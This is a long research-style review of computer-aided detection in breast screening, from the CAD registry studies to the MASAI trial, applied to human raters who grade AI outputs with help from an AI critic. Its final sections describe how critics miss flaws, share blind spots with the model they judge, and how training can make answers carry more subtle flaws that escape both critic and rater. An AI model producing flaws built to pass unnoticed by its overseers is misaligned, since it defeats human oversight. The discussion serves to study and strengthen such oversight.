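High rejection rates are weak evidence for this view. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the software's marks. But if only about 12 of every 2,000 marks are on a cancer, a perfect reader would reject more than 99% of them.

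The recall rate rose by nearly a third at the seven facilities in the 2007 study, so radiologists there must have followed some of the marks, unless something else caused the rise. In the 2015 study, recall rates were about the same with and without CAD, which fits Nishikawa's view better. But radiologists with CAD found more DCIS in that study, and if the marks caused that increase, radiologists were following at least some of them.

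The types of cancer detected give some support to the idea that CAD's gains and losses cancelled out. Because CAD is good at detecting microcalcifications, radiologists who rely on its marks should find more DCIS and perhaps fewer invasive cancers. The differences in the 2015 figures are in that direction, but the difference in invasive cancers was tiny and not statistically significant, so the figures can't establish that CAD caused radiologists to miss invasive cancers.

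The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If radiologists are ignoring useful marks, better training and fewer false marks should help, as Nishikawa proposed. If gains and losses are cancelling out, persuading radiologists to trust the software more could increase both, and the average might not change.

A poor average in routine practice also doesn't rule out a benefit from more careful use. Some prospective studies in which radiologists recorded a reading before they saw the marks found gains. Fenton suggested to Yee that doctors in everyday practice may not use the software effectively. Carl D'Orsi, a co-author of the 2007 study who also held shares in the ImageChecker's manufacturer, told Ridley that radiologists must use CAD only for a second look, as designed. Even if radiologists weren't doing this, the registry studies measured CAD as they actually used it, which is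 what an insurer needs to know.

### Payment after 2015

Lehman and colleagues concluded that insurers had no good reason to pay extra for CAD, and Fenton urged Medicare in a commentary to stop doing so. Lehman told HealthDay, in *Computer-Aided Mammograms May Not Be Worth the Cost*, that some centres might still want the software if it helped radiologists read faster, but that patients shouldn't bear the cost.

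The separate charge disappeared from the standard American billing codes on 1 January 2017. The insurer EmblemHealth (2016) told providers that the new mammogram codes included CAD. Medicare adopted the new definitions at the same time but kept its old code numbers for another year, which ICD10monitor's *Radiology Question for the Week of January 23, 2017* (2017) attributes to problems with Medicare's claims system. The codes covered a mammogram "including CAD when performed", so a practice billed the same code whether or not it used the software.

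The 2017 coding change did less than Fenton had asked for, since Medicare still paid for mammograms read with CAD. It's also unclear how much the accuracy studies influenced the change. AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?* presents it as a simplification of the billing codes.

The research had little visible effect on how many facilities used CAD. Radiology Business reports that 91.4% of digital mammography facilities used it in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016, although the researchers who collected these figures had expected a decline. In 2011, Berry gave several reasons for CAD's popularity: digital mammography equipment came with it built in, Medicare paid an extra $16.50 each time it was used, radiologists found the marks comforting, and its output could help them defend against a malpractice suit. Of these incentives, the 2017 change removed only the extra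 Medicare payment.

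## Prospective trials of computer marks and of newer AI

The registry studies found no net gain from CAD, but results favoured it in most prospective studies, in which researchers planned the comparison before anyone read the mammograms. The early prospective studies tested second-look reading and counted the additional cancers that radiologists detected after seeing the CAD marks.

Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey ran the best-known study of this kind at a community breast centre in Plano, Texas. The centre had bought a CAD unit in late 1998, and Ulissey recalls in *Computer-aided detection in mammography* that the purchasers wanted to know whether they had invested wisely. For a year the two radiologists read every screening mammogram unaided and then re-examined the areas the software had marked. According to CancerNetwork, they found 49 cancers, eight of them only because of the marks.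 All eight were at an early stage.

*Screening mammograms* (Morton, Whaley and colleagues, 2006) reports a larger study by the Mayo Clinic. The marks again added eight cancers, but radiologists had already found many more than in the earlier study.

| | Freer and Ulissey | Mayo Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 12,860 | 21,349 |
| Cancers found in the unaided reading | 41 | 105 |
| Cancers added after seeing the marks | 8 (+20%) | 8 (+8%) |
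| Recall rate before the marks | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| Recall rate after the marks | 7.7% | 10.8% |
| Extra recalls per extra cancer | about 19 | about 25 |

On these figures, CAD looks worthwhile. The Mayo radiologists found eight extra cancers by doing 21 extra biopsies, a slightly lower yield than for the biopsies they had already planned. In Texas, reading 60 mammograms with CAD took about 75 minutes instead of an hour.

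The Texas gain did not last. Ulissey writes that CAD later helped the centre find perhaps one or two extra cancers a year, although the centre was reading two to three times as many mammograms. That is at least an eightfold drop per mammogram. He suggests that the radiologists had learned from the marks, or that CAD had helped find the overlooked cancers in its first year, leaving fewer to find.

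The second explanation is weaker than it seems. AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011) reports an example from Robert Nishikawa, the CAD researcher who thought radiologists ignored most marks. Each year 100 new cancers appear, and radiologists miss 20 of them but find those 20 a year later. CAD is then introduced and halves the misses. The total found rises from 100 to 110 in the first year and returns to 100 in the second, but in both years the marks add ten cancers to what the radiologists found unaided. Clearing out overlooked cancers can therefore hide CAD's benefit in the total, but it shouldn't make the marks' own contribution fall sharply unless many of those first eight cancers had gone unnoticed for several years. The radiologists may also have started to dismiss the marks.

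### Why the measured gain cannot be negative

Levman defends second-look studies as the more trustworthy kind, because they compare two readings of the same mammogram and differences between groups of women can't distort the result. That is a real advantage over the registry studies. The trouble lies in how the studies define the gain:

1. The radiologist reads the mammogram, knowing that marks will follow, and records a decision.
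2. The marks appear. The radiologist may now recall a woman whom the first reading had passed, but does not withdraw a recall.
3. The researchers subtract the cancers found at step 1 from the total after step 2 and credit the difference to CAD.

Under these rules the total after step 2 can't be smaller than the total at step 1, so the worst possible result for CAD is no gain. Even software that placed its marks at random could show a gain, because a second look at any part of a mammogram sometimes reveals a cancer. Readers in the UK trial often changed their decisions between two readings of the same films, and a second-look study counts such changes only when they favour CAD.

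These studies don't include the comparison that matters, which is with a radiologist who expects no marks. Du-Crow and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment suggests that expecting marks may make the first reading less thorough. If so, the baseline already leaves out the cancers missed as a result, and CAD looks better than it should because the marks then recover some cancers that a careful reader would have found alone. In the following hypothetical example, the software marks 80 of 100 cancers.

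| | Marked cancers caught (of 80) | Unmarked cancers caught (of 20) | All cancers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reading, no marks expected | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Hurried first reading, marks expected | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Same reader after seeing the marks | 70 | 8 | 78 |

Two more women have a missed cancer than if the centre had never bought the software. A second-look study doesn't detect this harm because it compares only the last two rows, and it reports that CAD raised detection by 11%, from 70 to 78.

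The published counts do not show whether anything like this happened. The software left nine of the 49 Texas cancers unmarked, and 27 of the 113 at the Mayo Clinic. Radiologists found all of these, but a cancer that the software left unmarked and the radiologist missed would not be among the 49 or the 113.

Nishikawa accepts that the first reading may be cursory, but he also describes the opposite bias. Radiologists who are going to publish their results don't want colleagues to see how many cancers they missed, so they may read more carefully than usual at first, leaving fewer missed cancers for the marks to point out. He says we can't tell from the published studies which bias was present, if either was.

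Nishikawa calculated that, across seven large second-look studies, the marks raised the number of cancers found by 9.3% and recalls by 12.4%. The method can't produce a negative number, so 9.3% is weaker evidence than the same figure from a randomised trial, but it is still evidence that radiologists found some cancers because of the marks.

Taylor and Potts were less favourable to CAD in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* (2008), which pooled ten studies comparing one reader using CAD with one reader alone. The full version, *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (2008), gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.96 to 1.13 for detecting cancer, which includes no effect, and 1.09 to 1.12 for recall. Double reading in which a further opinion settled disagreements did better on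 both measures, with intervals of 1.02 to 1.15 for detection and 0.92 to 0.96 for recall. Nishikawa objected that the pooled studies included before-and-after comparisons, which he thinks can't measure CAD's benefit. He is right that the two designs measure different things, but excluding the before-and-after studies would leave only studies that cannot find harm.

### One reader with CAD against two without

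In countries that already pay for two readers, CAD might be able to replace one of them. Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen and colleagues tested this at three English screening centres in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). They randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both. The first two groups had only about 1,150 women each, so the main comparison is between the two ways of reading the same films in the third group.

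| | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found (of 227) | 199 (87.7%) | 198 (87.2%) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.06 | 7.02 |
| Women recalled | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |

Double reading and single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) found nearly the same number of cancers, but they disagreed on 57 of the 227 that at least one method found. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* reports that both methods found the same 170 cancers, so two readers found 29 that the reader with CAD missed, and the reader with CAD found 28 that the two readers missed. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) quotes the researchers' warning that the sensitivity figures for both methods are too high, because they did not yet have full data on interval cancers.

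The difference in recalls was small but statistically significant, and it may be partly due to procedure. When the two readers disagreed, a third reader or a pair of readers made the decision, according to NEJM Clinician. Gilbert thought that readers using CAD should have had such arbitration too, to keep recalls low.

This trial had no group in which one person read without CAD, although it is often cited as showing that CAD works. Estimating CAD's effect from its result therefore requires an assumption about how many more cancers were found by adding the second human reader. Earlier research put the increase at 4% to 14%. If the same held here, one unaided reader would have found between 6.2 and 6.8 cancers per 1,000 women, and CAD added between 0.2 and 0.8. That benefit is plausible, but the estimate depends on a figure from studies of other readers and other films.

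The design addressed one weakness of the second-look studies. Nishikawa praised it because readers got no CAD output in a small share of cases and knew this could happen, which gave them a reason to do the first reading properly. The readers were unusually practised, each with at least six years' experience and more than 5,000 cases a year, so a less experienced reader working alone with CAD might not match two colleagues.

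A follow-up by Jonathan James and colleagues looked at which cancers each method missed. Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology* reports that the software marked every cancer that appeared as microcalcifications but only half of those that appeared as distorted breast tissue. Two readers were more likely than one reader with CAD to recall women whose cancers appeared as distorted tissue. Reliance on the marks could explain why the reader with CAD did worse where the software missed more cancers, but so could the fact that a second person helps most with cancers that are hard to see.

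The review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* screened 1,049 abstracts, found four studies that met its criteria, and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to answer the question. Of the four, only Gilbert's was better than low quality. In an earlier British study of 6,111 women, one reader with CAD found 91.5% of the known cancers and double reading found 98.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

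### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, in Sweden, is much stronger evidence for a software aid than anything from the CAD era. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. They excluded 19 women and followed the rest for two years to find interval cancers.

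| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading also took 44% less reading work. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (P = 0.031).

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, and the trial was designed to show only that AI did not make them more common. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than with standard reading. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, just inside that limit. Because this range includes no difference, headlines about a 12% reduction overstate the result.

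Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Fewer of the AI group's interval cancers were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 against 48). These differences favour the AI group, but Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive.

Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, not from preventing interval cancers. Judging from the rates, screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, a difference of about 80, while only 11 fewer cancers surfaced between screens. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78.5%.

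Apart from chance, the other 70 or so cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screen or never caused trouble. If the AI led to earlier diagnosis of dangerous cancers, the trial understates its value, because standard reading is not penalised for a cancer that isn't found until the next screen. Levman made the same point about the registry studies. If many of the extra cancers were harmless, the trial overstates the AI's value. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is more encouraging than the older software's tendency to find DCIS. The researchers plan to study the next screening round, which should help show which is the case, because cancers found early in the AI group should be missing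 from that group's next round.

### What MASAI tested

The AI in the trial gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, examinations with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores to two.

The sorting accounts for nearly all of the saved work. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, which means 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a 45% reduction.

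The cause of the extra cancer detections is less clear. Removing a reader doesn't find cancers, so the gain must come from the information the AI gave the remaining radiologists or from the time it saved them. That information included the marks. But a radiologist who knows that a case is in the riskiest tenth also knows that cancer is far more common there than among unsorted mammograms, and in Kunar and colleagues' account of visual search, people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Sorting could therefore raise detection even without marks. To separate the two effects, a trial would need one group with only sorting and another with only marks, and MASAI had neither.

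Colonoscopy trials give better evidence on the effect of marks alone, because the software marks possible growths on the live video and doesn't decide how many doctors will look. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which marks raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a second trial, of 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Marks can therefore bring a large net gain, but these figures can't show whether doctors missed more of the growths that the software left unmarked, because a patient counts as a success once the doctor has found one adenoma.

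The same review cites a before-and-after study in which doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had such software, and in 22.4% when they worked without it after getting used to it. Detection might fall in a similar way if readers became less careful in their first reading of a mammogram. The study was not randomised and other things may have changed, so it only suggests that the software caused the drop.

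In the randomised MASAI trial, software that points things out to radiologists improved routine screening compared with two unaided readers instead of one, with no loss of specificity. This overturns one part of the older pessimism, because after the registry studies it was reasonable to think such software would not improve routine screening. Anyone who cites the 2007 or 2015 registry results as evidence about current AI now has to account for the MASAI result.

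The trial's published results do not separate marked from unmarked cancers, so they cannot show whether radiologists using AI miss more of the unmarked ones. Suppose the AI marks 90 of 100 cancers, and two unaided readers would catch 69 of those 90 and five of the other ten, for a sensitivity of 74%. With AI, radiologists might catch 78 of the 90 but only three of the ten. Sensitivity would then be 81%, close to MASAI's result, even though readers had become much worse at finding cancers the AI did not mark. Taib and colleagues found an even larger drop in detection of unmarked cancers in their experiment.

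There were 82 interval cancers in total, which limits how many cancers surfacing within two years a radiologist could have passed because the AI had shown nothing. Some of the 82 may be such cases, but they would be hard to tell apart from misses that happened because a low-risk case had one reader instead of two.

The trial's data could answer much of the question. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is running the same AI on the mammograms of the women who had standard reading. This will show which cancers in that group the AI would have scored as low-risk or left unmarked, so the team can compare how often radiologists caught such cancers with and without AI. Lång said the aim is to test whether AI reduces false alarms in low-risk examinations and missed cancers in high-risk ones. Evidence from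 the reader experiments suggests also testing whether AI increases missed cancers in low-risk examinations.

### Other trials of current AI

Sweden's other large study, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided the problem by keeping the AI's results from the radiologists while they read, so they couldn't relax over areas it had left unmarked. The AI acted as an extra reader, and a case that it scored above a set threshold went to the consensus conference even if no radiologist had flagged it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with 4% fewer recalls. People at the conference can still defer to the AI, because they see what it flagged, but the unaided readings are on record by then.

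The gain in cancers detected was smaller in ScreenTrustCAD than in MASAI. The difference does not show how many detections are lost by hiding the AI's output, because the two studies used different workflows and ScreenTrustCAD compared readings of the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled the two with a Korean study, AI-STREAM, and reported a detection ratio of 1.13 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55), but advised against using the figure because the three studies addressed different questions.

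| Study | Comparison | Cancers per 1,000 with AI | Cancers per 1,000 without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-STREAM (Korea) | One reader with and without AI | 5.70 | 5.01 |
| PRAIM (Germany) | AI-supported and standard double reading, not randomised | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Danish programme | After and before the introduction of AI | 8.2 | 7.0 |

AI-STREAM comes closest to answering the question that Gilbert's trial left open, because Korea's programme uses a single reader. Detection rose by 13.8% with no significant change in recalls. But if the radiologists recorded an unaided reading and then revised it, the result has the same limitation as the Texas and Mayo studies.

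The German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, is the largest, with more than 460,000 women. It shares the registry studies' main weakness, which is that women were not randomly assigned. The Danish figures could reflect other changes in the programme at the same time, although a 20.5% fall in recalls alongside higher detection is hard to explain by readers becoming more willing to recall. All these studies found more cancers with AI and none reported a significant rise in recalls, whereas studies of the older software often found more recalls without more cancers detected.

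England is about to run a much larger trial, EDITH. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomed the trial in November 2026 but warned that it would not relieve the present shortage of radiologists. If cancers are as common as in Gilbert's trial, at eight per 1,000 women, EDITH should include about 5,600. Even if the AI marked 90% of them, it would leave about 560 unmarked. That would be enough to measure how well radiologists find such cancers with and without AI, if the researchers run the software on every mammogram and report the unmarked cancers separately.

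## What these results predict for raters with an AI critic

None of the large trials has yet reported how well radiologists find the cancers that AI leaves unmarked. Predictions for raters must therefore rely on smaller experiments that scored marked and unmarked targets separately. Those experiments provide enough data to estimate what share of targets an aid must mark before it helps. They also show why a sensible person would search less carefully when an aid marks nothing.

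### How much coverage an aid needs

Suppose people using an aid find a share *m* of the faults it marks and a share *u* of the faults it leaves unmarked. If the aid's coverage is *c*, they find

*c* × *m* + (1 − *c*) × *u*

of all the faults. In Drew and colleagues' letter search, the aid marked 75% of the targets, and people using it found 97% of those and 56% of the rest. That makes 0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.56, or 87% of all targets, against 81% without the aid.

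An aid with lower coverage would do worse, because more of the targets would be ones that people find only 56% of the time. At the break-even point, people find the same share with the aid as without it. If *h* is the unaided share, the break-even coverage is

(*h* − *u*) ÷ (*m* − *u*) = (0.81 − 0.56) ÷ (0.97 − 0.56) = 0.61.

If the aid had marked only 40% of the targets and people had responded to it in the same way, they would have found 72% of all targets, nine percentage points fewer than with no aid.

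The calculation is this simple only because the marked and unmarked letters were equally hard to find. Unmarked cancers are usually harder to find than marked ones, so each group needs its own unaided baseline. If detection rises by *G* points for marked cancers and falls by *L* points for unmarked ones, the break-even coverage is *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

| Experiment | Gain on marked targets (points) | Loss on unmarked targets (points) | Break-even coverage | Actual coverage |
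|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter search | 16 | 25 | 61% | 75% |
| UK trial of the ImageChecker | 1.6 | 2.3 | 59% | 75% |
| Pasted masses, one kind of cancer | 4.6 | 10.1 | 69% | 60% |
| 2004 experiment with 20 unmarked cancers | −9 | 18 | None | 33% |

The near match between the first two rows is a coincidence. The break-even point depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, and in the UK trial both were small and uncertain. In the third row, the aid's coverage was below the break-even point, and volunteers did miss slightly more cancers with the aid than without it. The break-even point can also be very low. In the harder version of that task, with four cancers and four benign masses, volunteers lost almost nothing on unmarked cancers, though they were much more willing to report a mass.

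The 2004 experiment has no break-even point because readers with CAD did no better even on the cancers it had marked correctly. On these figures, readers would have done nine points worse with CAD even if it had marked every cancer. That gap may only reflect a difference between the two groups of readers. If so, the gain on marked cancers was about zero, which still could not offset the loss on the others.

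None of these figures account for false alarms. In the letter search, people found more targets with the aid at 75% coverage, but their overall discrimination did not improve significantly. An aid may therefore need more than 61% coverage to improve raters' discrimination as well as help them find more faults.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, wrote the same model in terms of misses and used it to ask which improvements to CAD are worth making. In their invented example, 90% of cancers are easy and 10% are difficult:

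| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Software misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when the software is right | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses when the software is wrong | 18% | 90% |

Readers miss 18.9% of all cancers in this example. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth lowers that only to 18.7%. The same cut on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, although only one cancer in ten is difficult. Even if the software missed nothing, readers would still miss 16.6% of cancers, because they overlook or dismiss some correct marks. Likewise, an AI critic helps raters very little by getting better at finding flaws they would have noticed anyway.

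The model treats readers' responses to an aid as fixed. Strigini and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, since readers may become less attentive as an aid gets better or change how they use it as it gets worse. Zheng et al. (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, tested the effect of mark quality. Seven radiologists read 120 cases without marks and with four sets of marks, which covered either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and added either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The radiologists did better than unaided when the marks had high coverage and few errors. Their performance fell as the marks got worse, and they missed more abnormalities in the unmarked areas. A break-even figure from a good aid is therefore probably too low for a poor one.

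*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* describes research in which people relied less on an aid as its reliability fell, but sometimes kept depending on it below a reliability of about 75%, when they would have done better to ignore it. That threshold isn't directly comparable with the 61% from the letter search, because reliability also counts the times the aid correctly indicates that nothing is wrong.

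### What a blank case tells the reader

Readers are partly justified in relaxing when CAD leaves a mammogram unmarked. Alberdi and colleagues report enough about the number of unmarked cases in their 2004 test set and the three sets of the UK trial to calculate how strongly a lack of marks suggests that there is no cancer. For the trial, they give only the lowest and highest counts among the sets, but these limit the totals to a narrow range.

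| | UK trial | 2004 test set |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer cases with no marks | 4 or 5 of 60 | 9 of 30 |
| Healthy cases with no marks | 23 to 28 of 120 | 18 of 30 |
| Odds of cancer in a blank case, relative to all cases | About a third | A half |
| Share of blank cases with cancer | About 1 in 7 | 1 in 3 |

In the trial, CAD left about 7.5% of the cancer cases and 21% of the healthy ones blank. A cancer case was therefore roughly a third as likely to be left blank as a healthy one, so a blank cut the odds of cancer to roughly a third. In the test set, the shares were 30% and 60%, so a blank only halved the odds. The paper's text gives the software's specificity on the test set as 27%, which would mean 8 blank healthy cases instead of 18, and a blank would then be no evidence against cancer. The counts in the paper's table are safer to use because they add up to the full 60 cases.

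The presence of marks was much less informative. CAD put at least one mark on about 93% of the trial's cancer cases but also on about 79% of the healthy ones, so the odds of cancer in a marked case were only 1.2 times the odds in all cases. Readers had good reason to give more weight to the absence of marks than to their presence.

*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) calls this "normative reliance", because a rational decision-maker would do the same. The FDA in effect told readers to ignore missing marks altogether, which means discarding information. The handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection* (Alberdi and colleagues) calls such advice potentially "normatively incorrect", but allows that it might work as a simple rule if readers could follow it.

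The harm comes from applying the same discount where the aid is weaker. Readers in the 2004 experiment were used to sets in which about one in seven of the cases CAD left unmarked had cancer. In the new set, one in three did, partly because CAD missed more of the cancers and partly because there were more cancers. Some readers did not notice that CAD was missing more, and eight of the ten who answered the questionnaire thought the new set had no more cancers than the old ones.

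A rater could make the same mistake. Suppose half of a model's answers contain a serious flaw, and the critic flags 80% of the flawed answers and 30% of the sound ones. Then 22% of the unflagged answers are flawed. The rater then moves to a more specialised subject, where the critic flags only 40% of flawed answers. If the other rates stay the same, 46% of the unflagged answers are now flawed, close to the 50% among all answers. A rater who still checks unflagged answers as lightly as before will approve many that an unaided rater would have examined properly.

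People make a similar inference about news. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people rate unlabeled false headlines as more accurate. It also showed with a formal model that someone who weighs evidence correctly could respond this way.

None of this requires much trust in the aid. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) distinguish *compliance*, acting because an aid gives a warning, from *reliance*, not acting because it gives none. Their readers relied on the absence of CAD marks even while saying they mistrusted CAD, which makes sense when most marks are false. Training raters to be sceptical of an AI critic may therefore lead them to accept fewer mistaken criticisms without helping them catch the flaws the critic misses.

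### Six predictions

The mammography and visual-search results suggest six predictions for raters, some much better supported than others.

1. Raters with a critic will find fewer of the flaws it doesn't mention than they would have found alone. This is the best-supported prediction, because losses on unmarked targets appeared with volunteers and radiologists, and with old and new software. A fair test needs people to rate the same outputs without the critic, because unmentioned flaws are probably harder for everyone.

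2. The loss will be largest on outputs for which the critic reports nothing. In the 2004 experiment, the gap between readers with and without CAD was 25 points on blank cancer cases and 13 points on cases with marks only in the wrong place. The inference from missing marks would explain the difference, since a blank case is the strongest reassurance an aid can give. The pasted-mass experiments support this less firmly, because blank images did more harm than misplaced marks in the simple task but not in the harder one.

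3. Average accuracy will hide the loss. Even a critic well above its break-even coverage can make raters much worse on the flaws it leaves out, and a company that compares only overall scores will see an improvement. Averages also depend on the mix of cases. Alberdi and colleagues note in their chapter that the gains and losses in the UK trial happened to cancel for that sample, and that another sample could have produced a net benefit or a net harm. A critic that helps on a test set of easy answers could therefore do harm on harder ones.

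4. Strong raters will lose more than weak ones. A rater who would have found only 10% of the unmentioned flaws can lose at most 10 points on them, while one who would have found 60% has far more to lose. The direct evidence from mammography is shaky, since it rests on six readers. Alberdi and colleagues cite a closer parallel, a study of spelling and grammar checkers by Galletta and colleagues, in which errors that the software missed did more damage to people with stronger language skills. Researchers should measure each rater's skill on a separate set of outputs, so that raters who were merely lucky the first time do not appear to have got worse.

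5. Raters who confirm one flaw from the critic's list will stop looking sooner. The evidence on satisfaction of search is mixed, and in several experiments radiologists became more reluctant to report a second abnormality without clearly searching less. Berbaum's method would transfer easily to text. Researchers could prepare two versions of an answer that differ only in whether they contain an obvious flaw, have the critic point it out, and see how often raters find a second flaw that is in both. If raters only have to pass or fail the answer, stopping after one serious flaw is sensible. It does damage when they have to score the answer, compare it with another or list everything wrong with it.

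6. Rating an output before seeing the critique will help only if the first look stays careful. Recording a first judgement stops raters from quietly dropping a concern because the critic did not share it. It can't restore a search they never made.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) give two reasons to doubt that recording a first decision is enough. The extra step takes time, so busy people may search less to make up for it. Before they see the aid's output, people may also set a stricter standard for raising a concern. A screening programme can recall only a limited number of women, and readers know that CAD's marks will add some recalls, so they may pass a borderline case at first and wait to see whether CAD marks it. If the case is a cancer and CAD doesn't mark it, they miss it without breaking a rule or reversing a decision. Raters who expect an AI critique could likewise pass a doubtful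 paragraph and wait to see whether the critique mentions it.

A test of the sixth prediction should therefore compare first ratings from people who know they will see a critique with ratings from people who expect none. Comparing ratings before and after the critique would miss the problem, as it did in the second-look studies of CAD.

### Where rating differs from mammography

Unlike a mark, which shows only a location, a critique gives reasons that a rater can check. A rater who reads that an answer cites the wrong tax year, for example, can look up the year. Raters should therefore act on correct criticisms more often than readers in the UK trial acted on correct marks, which they often passed over. That would raise the gain and lower the break-even coverage. If the gain in the letter search had been 30 points with the same loss of 25, the break-even coverage would have been 45%, although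 97% is already close to the ceiling in that task.

An AI critic's reasons also have drawbacks. A persuasive argument for a mistaken criticism is harder to reject than a CAD mark on healthy tissue, and it takes longer to check. If a rater has 15 minutes for an answer and spends ten on three criticisms, five are left for everything else. Detailed criticism of one passage may also lead raters to think that the critic examined the other passages just as closely, and so to be too reassured by its lack of comment on them.

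Flaws are far more common in AI outputs than cancers are in screening. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,957 questions on which both people and models make mistakes, and the AI got about 35% of them wrong. The researchers picked difficult tasks, so the rate in everyday use is much lower, but even 5% would be about eight times the rate of cancer in American screening. Raters should therefore be less prone to missing flaws because they are rare. They also get more practice at finding flaws the critic leaves out, provided somebody tells them when they have missed one. But one long answer can easily contain several flaws, so stopping after the first matters more than it does in screening, where a single finding is enough to recall the woman.

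A blank result may also be less common with a critic than with CAD. According to *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), all five language models tested produced some criticism whenever they were asked to review a claim. One of the researchers checked a sample of 100 reviews and found that 44 identified the real flaw and the other 56 raised some other concern. If critics behave like this in use, raters will rarely meet the situation in which readers' performance suffered most in 2004. They will more often see a criticism that misses the real flaw, which is like a CAD mark in the wrong place, where the evidence of harm is weaker. A company could change this by hiding low-confidence criticisms, which would spare raters some false alarms but bring back the blank cases.

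A critic that always finds something to criticise may still leave large parts of the output uncriticised. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that recent language models draw most of their criticism of research papers from the appendix. The comparison with human reviewers is imperfect because the human reviews came from different papers and years. Still, if a critic concentrates on the appendix, a lack of criticism of the main text is weak evidence that the main text is sound. A rater who knows only the critic's average coverage will trust it too much on the main text.

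Coverage can also depend on the wording of the request. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, on papers with 145 planted errors. Both caught only a small fraction of the errors, and a one-sentence instruction to verify the content roughly doubled that fraction. Both models are old, so their low scores are weak evidence about current critics. The effect of the instruction is more relevant, because a coverage figure measured with one set of instructions may not hold with another. By contrast, the makers of CAD could measure its coverage once for each version of the software.

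The critic may share blind spots with the model it judges, a problem with no equivalent in mammography. If both learned the same false claim from similar training data, the critic will not flag it in the model's output. The critic can also miss the same flaws as the rater, just as CAD and radiologists tended to miss the same cancers.

Shi and colleagues measured how much two sources' errors overlap, using a correlation that is 0 when the sources err independently and 1 when they err on exactly the same questions. The correlation was 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini, which come from different companies, and 0.41 between people and models. So people working without AI are a better source of corrections than a second model with similar accuracy, but those corrections are lost if a critic leads raters to stop looking for errors themselves.

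Models may also share standards for good work. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by AI, while an AI judge strongly preferred the AI's. The judge's choices gave the human reviews a score of 310 and those by GPT-5.2 a score of 2,490, where a higher score means winning more comparisons. Choosing between drafts is a different task from listing their flaws, so this doesn't show that a critic would miss particular errors. But a critic with the same preference would tend to leave out weaknesses that fluent writing hides.

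A model trained on ratings adapts to the raters and their critic, whereas tumours don't adapt to detection software. Training makes answers with recognised flaws less common. It doesn't reduce flaws that both the critic and the rater miss, and it makes those flaws more common if they make answers look better. Suppose a model's answers contain 800 conspicuous flaws and 200 subtle ones, and the critic points out 90% of the conspicuous flaws and 20% of the subtle ones. Training then removes far more of the conspicuous flaws.

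| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous flaws | 800 | 160 |
| Subtle flaws | 200 | 160 |
| Critic's coverage | 76% | 55% |
| Flaws found by raters with the critic | 87% | 79% |
| Flaws found by raters without it | 81% | 81% |

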